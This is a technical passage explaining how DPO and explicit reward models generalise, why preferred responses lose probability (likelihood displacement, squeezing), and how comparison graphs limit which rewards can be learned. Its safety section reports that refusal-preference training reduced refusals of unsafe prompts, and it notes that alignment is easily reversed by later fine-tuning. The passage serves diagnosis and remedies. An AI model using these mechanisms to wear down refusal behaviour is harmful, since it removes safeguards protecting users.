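"Absolutely" with "Yes": 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = −0.44

"Absolutely" with "No": 0 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.36 = −0.24

With the label "Yes over No", the reward of "Absolutely" changes in proportion to −0.44 − (−0.24) = −0.20, so it falls even though "Absolutely" is a paraphrase of the chosen response. On the same scale, "Yes" gains 0.80 and "No" loses 1.20.

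The update raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the score of "No" by the same amount, but leaves the score of "Absolutely" unchanged. The probability of "Absolutely" still falls, because "Yes" is more probable than "No" and so the softmax's normalising total grows. If "No" had been more probable, the probability of "Absolutely" would have risen.

### A theorem about words that never appear in training

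The example covers a single step. Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about training from start to finish, under these assumptions:

- The representations stay fixed.
- Every response in the training data is one token long.
- Each type of model has some setting of its last layer that ranks all the training pairs correctly.
- The learning rate is below a certain limit, and the implicit model's reference model is the language model it started from.

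The test pairs consist of two tokens that do not occur as responses in the training data. Under these conditions, both types of model end up ranking every training pair correctly. The implicit reward model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every step, even if the representations are excellent. The explicit reward model eventually ranks at least those test pairs correctly that the widest separator of the training pairs gets right. (This is the u of a given length that makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible.)

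The proof starts from the fact that, with fixed representations, the implicit model is a logistic regression, like the explicit one. Both responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, so the softmax total cancels from the gap. The gap is then the prompt's representation multiplied by the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. Since both models' losses are convex and some parameter setting ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent drives both losses to zero.

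The implicit model's loss always has zero gradient with respect to an unseen token's row, so the row never changes. The token's reward may still change with the softmax total, but for a given prompt it changes by the same amount for all unseen tokens. Two unseen tokens therefore always have equal rewards, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right. For the explicit model, the proof uses a known result that gradient descent on such data turns u towards the separator with the widest margin.

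This result depends largely on the representations being fixed. If training also changes the prompt's representation, the scores of all tokens change, and tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix change by similar amounts. An implicit reward model that learns to prefer "Yes" could then also raise the reward of "Absolutely". Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens in real training.

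### An experiment with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that test for personality traits and opinions. Each prompt asks the language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This time training changed all the parameters, including those that produce the representations.

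The test responses had new wordings. The agreeing ones were "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely", and the disagreeing ones were "I lean toward not really" and "I lean toward nope".

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses, training prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Original responses, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased responses, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
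| Paraphrased responses, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models ranked almost every paraphrased pair the wrong way round, whereas the theorem predicts 50% accuracy for unseen tokens. The formula for ρ may explain this. Suppose that "yes" is more probable than "no" after "My response would be", but less probable than "no" after "I lean toward". Training the model to favour "yes" then lowers the probability of "certainly" in the first context and raises that of "nope" in the second. This is a conjecture, because Razin and colleagues did not report these probabilities.

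Changing the learning rate or β did not affect the outcome. But the test used only two new wordings on each side, and each side had its own opening words. A figure near 2% therefore shows that paraphrasing can reverse a preference, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

### Experiments on chat and maths data

More realistic tests gave smaller and less uniform differences. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to maths problems. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 preserved the meaning.

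The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | Explicit, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Explicit, maths training | Implicit, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
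| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback. Both types had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the difference lies in how they generalise. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy more. The implicit models were already less accurate on the original test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to the same cause, since new responses to similar prompts also use different words from the training responses. This is plausible, but the chat results alone don't establish it.

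The maths results are stronger evidence. Explicit and implicit reward models each ranked 97% of the RewardMATH test pairs correctly. On the maths pairs in RewardBench, the explicit models ranked 98.8% correctly, while the implicit models were close to chance. Razin and colleagues regard the switch from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within the same subject, but the two datasets may differ in other ways too.

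When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit models did as well or better in several tests. After chat training, they beat the explicit models by 22 points on RewardBench's maths pairs and by 8 points on its code pairs. After maths training, they were 14 points ahead on code. A theory about wording doesn't predict such a large advantage, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it. Each test set had at most 200 pairs, but the pattern on code was consistent, with no explicit model trained on chat data beating its implicit counterpart by more than one point.

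Other work finds that reward models can be robust to rewording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences, had a language model rewrite every response with different vocabulary and syntax. The reward models' preferences stayed largely the same.

### Does having to write responses hold implicit models back?

Earlier work suggested another reason why implicit reward models are less accurate. To give a correct response a high reward, an implicit model must make that response more probable, so it has to learn to find solutions as well as check them. Finding a solution is often harder than checking one, so an implicit model might be less accurate than a model that only has to learn to check.

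Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to rank correct responses above incorrect ones without learning to generate correct responses. Suppose we multiply any reference model's probability for every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The resulting model's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, so it ranks all such pairs correctly. Yet its chance of generating a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. If the reference model's chance is one in a billion and δ/β is 5, the new model's chance is only about 148 in a billion.

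A small β loosens the limit. At β = 0.01, a gap of 1 would allow the probability to grow by a factor of e^100. But correct ranking requires only a positive gap, and a gap of 0.05 again limits the growth to a factor of 148.

An experiment confirmed that this can happen in training. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network of points that visit each point once. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, the implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. None of the routes sampled from the implicit models, one per network, was a Hamiltonian cycle.

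This rules out the difficulty of writing as a necessary cause of inaccurate rewards. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether the same difficulty explains why language models trained with DPO often perform worse than those trained with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, they also ruled out two smaller differences between the model types as explanations. An explicit model still did better on reworded responses when it averaged the representations at all tokens instead of using the last one, and an implicit model still did worse when its formula left out the reference model.

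A third type of reward model prompts a language model to judge whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After maths training, this type ranked 91.8% of RewardBench's maths pairs correctly, against 51.5% for implicit models. Its reward is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every response. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, though the comparison is imperfect because the third type was trained with a different loss.

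### Which behaviours a model learns first

When a dataset teaches several behaviours, the updates for one also affect the others. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) analysed this for DPO. It also used Persona, but with fixed responses. Each prompt asks whether the language model would say a given statement. For a persona such as agreeableness, the chosen response is "Yes" if the statement fits the persona and "No" if it conflicts with the persona.

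Suppose that training changes only the unembedding matrix. Before the first step every gap is 0, so every pair has an error weight of 0.5. A label of "Yes" pushes the difference between the rows for "Yes" and "No" towards the prompt's representation, and a label of "No" pushes it away. With equally many of both, the first update is proportional to

b = average representation of fitting statements − average representation of conflicting statements

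Im and Li call the length of this difference the behaviour's distinguishability. When the dataset contains several behaviours, the first update follows the average of their vectors b and improves each behaviour in proportion to the inner product of that average and that behaviour's b.

For example, let one behaviour have b = (4, 0) and another b = (0, 1). Their average is (2, 0.5), and their inner products with it are 8 and 0.5, so the first behaviour improves 16 times as fast. If the second behaviour instead has b = (−1, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5) and the inner products are 6 and −1, so the first update makes the second behaviour worse. The longer vector dominates for the same reason that pairs with distant representations dominate the training of explicit reward models.

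For later steps, Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the unembedding matrix moves by at most an amount proportional to distinguishability and the number of steps. A second theorem gives a lower limit, which is needed to show that more distinguishable behaviours are faster to learn. When the representations vary little around their averages, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards b at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability, though only for a limited number of steps.

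Experiments with Llama-2-7B were consistent with this. Among five behaviours trained separately, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones. When two behaviours were trained together, their losses fell at similar rates if their inner products were similar, but one fell much faster if the inner products differed widely, as for "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that". The same patterns appeared when training changed all the parameters, and with Mistral-7B. DPO will tend to learn a behaviour late if it is hard to distinguish, even if it is the one developers care about most.

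These experiments test how preferences spread to new prompts, whereas the experiments with paraphrases test how they spread to new responses. Razin and colleagues cite a later proof by Im and Li that implicit reward models can generalise to unseen prompts if the responses stay the same. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared DPO's updates with the responses that the fully trained model would write freely to held-out prompts. The updates pointed towards those responses at every checkpoint it tested.

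DPO also changes the model's representations. Im and Li found that it moved the representations of fitting and conflicting statements further apart, which should speed up any later training on these statements, even with the opposite labels. When they tested this by reversing the labels, the loss fell considerably faster for models that had already learned the original preferences than for the base model.

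Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend this kind of first-order analysis from single responses to the total probability that a model writes an aligned response, such as a safe one. Their main results concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given responses, rather than preference pairs. They too find that later training can easily reverse alignment, especially if the model's aligned responses have become very uniform. But a model that has lost its aligned behaviour relearns it faster than it first learned it.

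## When training lowers the reward of the preferred response

Training with DPO often makes a language model less likely to write the responses that labellers preferred. Both the chosen and the rejected responses become less probable, but the rejected ones fall further, so the gap between them widens as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. Because the reference model doesn't change, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses falls too.

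Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Suppose the reference model writes A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and C with 0.5, and the only training pair has A chosen and B rejected. A language model that writes A with probability 0.2, C with 0.8 and never writes B has a loss of zero, because A is infinitely more probable than B. But A has lost a third of its probability to C, which was not in the training pair. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response reaches its lowest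 loss only when A has probability 1.

Training on this loss can cause displacement, but doesn't always. As in the earlier example with flattery, a small step lowers the chosen reward when a·b > |a|², where a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected rewards. This is common in language models because two responses to the same prompt often share words and have similar representations.

### The squeezing effect

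DPO's update raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. Lowering the rejected response's can cause what Ren and Danica Sutherland named the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, most of the probability moves to whatever response the model already favoured.

Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with probabilities of 20%, 5% and 75%, and the label is "A over B". A gradient step of size 1 that lowers B's log-probability changes the logits by +0.20 for A, −0.95 for B and +0.75 for C. The logits of A and C rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so C's rises most. The table gives the probabilities after each part of the update and after both.

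| Step | Changes in the scores of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Push B down | +0.20, −0.95, +0.75 | 13.2% | 1.0% | 85.8% |
| Pull A up | +0.80, −0.05, −0.75 | 52.6% | 5.6% | 41.8% |
| Both | +1, −1, 0 | 41.4% | 1.4% | 57.2% |

Pushing B down lowers A's probability by a third, even though the step raised A's score. If B had started at 75% and C at 5%, the same push would have raised A from 20% to 27.7%. Ren and Sutherland proved that, with fixed representations, such a push always lowers the probability of the rejected response and raises that of the most probable other response. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) restate this general result in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*.

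But the last row shows that A gains once the pull is included. The two parts' effects on C's score cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability can never fall when a language model trains on one pair of single-token responses and the prompt's representation stays fixed. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain displacement, at least in this simplest case.

### What changes when the representation moves

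To find the missing cause, Razin and colleagues let training change the prompt's representation h as well as the unembedding matrix. They treat h as a set of free parameters and assume very small steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, their result can be written as

rate of change of log π(A) = β × error weight × [(w(A) − w̄) · (w(A) − w(B)) + (1 − π(A) + π(B)) × |h|²]

where w(A) and w(B) are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix and w̄ is the average of all rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The second term comes from training the matrix and is never negative. The first comes from moving h in the direction w(A) − w(B), and it can be negative. Multiplying it out gives a term in −w(A)·w(B), so the preferred token tends to lose more when its row resembles the rejected token's.

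The same calculation shows where the probability goes. For any other token z, the log-probability changes at the rate

β × error weight × [w(z) · (w(A) − w(B)) + a constant that is the same for every z]

The tokens that gain most are those whose rows point in the direction of the difference between A and B. If A and B have similar meanings, most of what they share cancels, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of A.

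For example, suppose that each row has one entry, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes", and that h starts at 0, so each token has a probability of one third. The label is "No" over "Never". The difference between their rows is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the update increases h. The matrix doesn't change in this first step because its gradient is proportional to h, which is 0. If h moves to 0.3, the scores become −0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. "No" falls from 33.3% to 28.1% and "Never" to 20.8%, while "Yes" rises to 51.1%, because increasing h favors tokens with higher entries and "Yes" has the highest.

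Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real language models. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one random Persona prompt and one pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Language model | Label | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
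|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

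The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the notable gains went to versions of the same word with a space or a lower-case letter. Answers with opposite meanings gained when the two tokens in the pair were similar. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or output tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. None of these is necessary for displacement, since it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair of tokens and in models trained without the prior fine-tuning.

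### A score for finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, the rate also depends on inner products between the representations at every position of the two responses. Their coefficients are the same ρ that governs how implicit rewards spread to other responses. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

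CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

Here H is the sum of the representations from which the language model predicts each token of a response. A high score predicts displacement. The score has the same form as the condition for a falling reward, a·b − |a|², but with summed representations in place of gradients.

To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained language models with DPO on each subset separately. In every model, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more on subsets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subset. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict these changes: the number of edits that turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final representations.

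Part of the score's success may come from length. Nearly all the inner products are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a rejected response longer than the chosen one raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version of the score that divides by the responses' lengths.

### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

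The most serious example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already refused most of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model determined which was preferred.

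DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell similarly on test prompts. The data contained no reward for being helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No over Never". Training lowered the probability of both refusals, and some of that probability shifted to responses that complied. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Both kinds of pairs tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

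The size of the effect depends heavily on training details. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test by training Gemma for one pass over the data, DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%.

### How pairs affect one another

Displacement can also come from training on many pairs at once. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared updates from single pairs with an update from a whole dataset. They collected four responses to each of 64 prompts: a chosen one, a rejected one, an unrelated one, and a light rewording of the chosen one.

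They first took one step on each pair separately, starting from the same model every time. The chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, while the unrelated one hardly changed. The reworded response, which was not in the pair, also became more probable. They then took one step on all the pairs together, and many of the chosen responses became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "semantic spillover", meaning that the update for one pair also affects similar responses in other pairs.

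Razin and colleagues derive when this happens for one-token responses. If two prompts have similar representations, training on the second prompt's pair lowers the reward of the first prompt's preferred token in two cases. Either that token is the rejected one in the second pair, or it is absent from that pair and the model, given the first prompt, assigns a higher probability to the pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. For the same reason, the label "Yes over No" lowered the reward of "Absolutely" in the earlier example.

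Spillover is a real mechanism, but the experiment doesn't measure its share of the fall in reward. The combined step summed the gradients of all the pairs instead of averaging them, so it could be much longer than any single step. To first order, the combined step's effect on a response is the sum of the separate steps' effects. Comparing this sum with the observed change would show how much came from spillover and how much from the length of the step.

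### When displacement does harm

The chosen responses' average log-probability can fall even when the model is learning correctly. In the running example, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the reference model writes each response a third of the time, and each pair is compared equally often. A is the chosen response in 48.7% of the comparisons, and B or C is chosen in the rest. At β = 0.1, the language model that matches the true preferences exactly writes A 99.99% of the time. A's log-probability has risen by 1.1, while those of B and C have each fallen by 8.9, so the average over chosen responses has fallen by 4.0. The average falls because labellers sometimes choose B or C, which should become less probable. This counts as displacement under the definition, even though the model now almost always writes the best response.

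Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues point out that in mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is harmful. Ordinary chat has many good answers, and DPO's success there suggests that displacement is often benign.

Yin and colleagues examined both situations by training small coding models on 2,500 pairs and tracking the log-probabilities of several kinds of response. Under DPO, all the tracked responses became less probable, including variants of the chosen and rejected ones. The probability of the chosen responses fell even when supervised fine-tuning came first. They expected this to be harmful when the chosen program is verifiably correct, but thought it might help when the goal is efficiency, because a better program than the chosen one may exist.

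The results on correctness fit the first expectation. The experiment measured how many of 500 problems each of six language models could solve in five attempts after training. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat DPO alone for all six models. Adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered the score for five and left it unchanged for the sixth. The largest Qwen model's score, for example, fell from 27.0% to 25.8%. But DPO alone still improved on the original model in five of the six, so displacement did not cancel all the benefit of training.

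The evidence for a benefit to efficiency is weaker. Adding DPO raised the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution in four models, but by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two problems. In another model, the share fell by 2.6 points. The proportion of correct solutions that were efficient rose in five of the six models. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of displacement, since DPO changes a language model in other ways.

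### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the language model over the data, without any training, but the filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models avoided displacement without filtering, but such data are more expensive.

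Filtering may also remove useful pairs. A correct program and a nearly identical one with a bug could have a high score, and NormBT gives such close pairs more weight. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because NormBT is for explicit reward models, where a fall in both responses' rewards doesn't affect what a language model writes. With DPO, a developer may have to choose between teaching the model fine distinctions and avoiding displacement.

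Another remedy adds a likelihood term, −λ log π(chosen), to the loss. Razin and colleagues show that this adds λ|a|² to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes, where a is now the gradient of that log-probability. The addition is never negative, but it reverses a fall only if λ is large enough. With gradients of (1, 0) for the chosen response and (2, 0) for the rejected one, β = 1 and an error weight of 0.5, the chosen log-probability falls at a rate of 0.5 without the term, so λ must exceed 0.5. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more.

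The likelihood term also trains the language model to imitate the chosen response even when both responses are poor, and its influence increases as the gaps grow and the error weights shrink. Yin and colleagues counter this with a mixed loss that gives the likelihood term less weight as the chosen response becomes more probable. In their experiments, the mixed loss raised the probability of the chosen responses on both correctness and efficiency data.

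Luo and colleagues change the optimiser instead of the data or the loss. Their explanation uses the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes in each direction of the scores. The residual is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled token and 0 for the rest. An ordinary training step multiplies the residual's component in a direction with curvature λ by about 1 − ημλ, which shrinks it. Here μ is the squared length of the representation, and λ is unrelated to the weight of the likelihood term. A step that pushes a response down reverses the sign, so the component is multiplied by about 1 + ημλ and grows fastest where the curvature is highest. They identify this growth as the source of squeezing.

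Their remedy is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, the program moves the parameters a short distance ρ (not the coefficient above) in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This adds a correction proportional to λ², which, with the right sign, slows the growth in high-curvature directions. Doing this for the whole network nearly doubles the training time. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the output layer and adds 2 to 3% to the training time.

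The theory assumes fixed representations, the setting in which a single pair of tokens cannot show displacement. It therefore explains the push on the rejected response better than the combined update. Still, in tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware minimisation raised the chosen responses' probability and stopped the growth of the most probable ones. The refusal test with Gemma gave these refusal rates:

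| Training | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on the half of the data selected by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both remedies | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test rates are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests 65 test prompts. If so, logits-SAM alone produced only two more refusals than the untrained model, while the two remedies together produced ten more.

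Logits-SAM's results also depend on ρ. Luo and colleagues tried four values with Pythia on dialogue and summarisation, and compared the outputs with the earlier fine-tuned model's responses and with the human-preferred ones. Only ρ = 0.0001 beat plain DPO on all four measures. With ρ = 0.01, the win rate against the fine-tuned model in dialogue fell from 70.5% to 65.5%.

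## Which rewards can be learned from the pairs that were sampled

Each update starts from a pair that someone chose to compare. The updates add up over the dataset, so a pair's influence on the total depends on how often it appears.

### Sampling weights in the gradient

With free rewards, one comparison of A and B changes A's reward by η(p − q) on average, where p is the true and q the predicted probability that A wins. Pukdee and colleagues derive the corresponding gradient for a dataset with many different pairs. It gives

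average change in r(A) = η × sum over j of w(A, j) × (p(A, j) − q(A, j))

Here j runs over the other responses, and w(A, j) is the pair's share of the comparison distribution. With shared parameters, the weights stay the same, and each pair contributes w × (p − q) × the gradient of its gap. A pair with a weight of 0 contributes nothing, however wrong the model's prediction for it is.

DPO behaves the same way. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a language model with one free score per response. The gradient for a response's score is again a sum over pairs, weighted by how often the developer samples them. A response that never appears in a comparison therefore keeps its initial score, like the unseen tokens in Razin and colleagues' theorem.

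Suppose half of all comparisons are between A and B and the other half are between B and C, so A and C are never compared. All three rewards start at 0, and η is 0.1. The first average update raises A's reward to 0.012 and lowers B's to −0.012. C's reward stays at 0, because the model already predicts correctly that B and C each win half the time. B's reward is now below C's, so later updates bring the two closer together, and C's reward falls as well. Training ends with A at 0.667 and both B and C at −0.333.

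### Chains of comparisons

The gap between A and C has reached its true value of 1, even though no label compared them. It is the sum of the gap between A and B, which the labels set to 1, and the gap between B and C, which they set to 0. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 73.1% of the time.

This inference depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If labellers would choose C over A, these comparisons would not show it. A model that estimates a separate probability for every pair would avoid this mistake, but it could not predict the result of A against C.

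If every comparison pits A against B, the loss is the same whether C's reward is 5 or −5. If all three rewards start at 0, training moves A's to 0.5 and B's to −0.5 and leaves C's at 0. C actually beats B 50% of the time, but the model predicts 62.2%, solely because C's reward started at 0.

Statisticians describe preference pairs as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that labellers have compared. The graph is connected if a chain of lines links every response to every other. If it isn't connected, one can add a constant to all rewards in one separate part without changing any prediction about the data. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) therefore assume a connected graph throughout *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a fixed set of items that follow the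 Bradley-Terry model, the estimated gaps between rewards approach the true ones if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line keeps growing.

Real preference datasets are far from this ideal. Comparisons normally stay within one prompt, so different prompts form separate parts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that even within a prompt, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. Fitting a table of free rewards works well for Chatbot Arena, but for a typical preference dataset it would give only the reward gap within each pair, not how the pairs relate.

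### Links through shared parameters

The network connects the isolated pairs because it computes all rewards from the same parameters. In a linear layer with fixed representations, comparisons can determine the weights u only in directions where the representations of compared responses differ. Liu and colleagues make the same point about linear reward models in general.

For example, let the first entry of a representation measure accuracy and the second length. The representations are (1, 2) for A, (0, 2) for B and (0, 6) for C, so C is longer and less accurate than A. Suppose u starts at (0, 0.3), so the untrained model gives slightly higher rewards for length. Training on A against B raises the weight on accuracy to 1, which gives the correct gap of 1 between their rewards, but the weight on length stays at 0.3 because A and B are equally long. The rewards are then 1.6 for A, 0.6 for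 B and 1.8 for C, so the model ranks C above A.

Comparing a short and a long response to a completely different prompt would help, because it changes the same weight on length, whereas more comparisons of A with B would not. Sharing weights in this way lets a reward model rank responses that no chain of comparisons connects, but the ranking is only as good as the assumption that length matters equally for both prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward learning as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and with shared parameters, coverage depends on the representations as well as on the list of pairs.

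### Information in one comparison

Even when the comparisons do determine a gap, some reveal more about it than others. Suppose labellers compare the same two responses n times. The share of wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The estimated gap is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, and a small change in the share of wins changes it by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Squaring this factor and multiplying by the variance gives

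variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n × p(1 − p))

Each comparison adds p(1 − p), its Fisher information, to the precision of the estimate. This amount is greatest when both responses are equally likely to win.

| True gap | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
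| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,415 |

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. For a linear reward model, they measure the information in a comparison as p(1 − p) times the outer product of the difference between the two representations with itself. A comparison is therefore most informative about u when the representations are far apart but the outcome is still uncertain. These conditions conflict to some extent, because distant representations tend to produce large reward gaps, which make the outcome more predictable.

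The information in a comparison also depends on the labeller. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models labellers who respond to only a fraction of the true reward gap. The information in an evenly matched comparison is proportional to the square of that fraction, so a labeller who responds to half the gap provides a quarter as much as one who responds to all of it.

When the reward gap between two responses is large, its size is hard to estimate, but it is easy to tell which response is better. After 100 comparisons at a gap of 2, the standard error is 0.31, which leaves almost no doubt about the better response. At a gap of 0.1, the standard error is only 0.2, but that is twice the gap, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign.

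### How errors add along a chain

When A and C are linked only through B, the estimated gap between them includes the errors of both links. These errors are independent, so their variances add. With 100 evenly matched comparisons per link, the estimated gap across one link has a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2. Across two links, the variance is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.28. Across ten links, the standard error is 0.63.

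Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p). In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two responses equals the effective resistance between them. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower the total. If labellers also compare A directly with C 100 times, the direct route has a resistance of 0.04 and the route through B has 0.08. Together, the two routes have a resistance of 0.027, which gives a standard error of 0.16.

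So the indirect route improves the estimate even for a pair that labellers have compared directly. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses this to explain an advantage of reward models over models that estimate each pair's probability separately. With K responses, a reward model can pool the K − 1 comparisons that involve each response, while the other kind of model has only the labels for the pair it is estimating. The advantage holds if a single reward per response can describe the preferences.

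The layout of the comparisons therefore matters, as does their number. In the next table, each layout has ten equally good responses and 900 comparisons spread evenly over its pairs.

| Layout | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Largest standard error of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through all ten | 9 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | about 43 | 0.41 |
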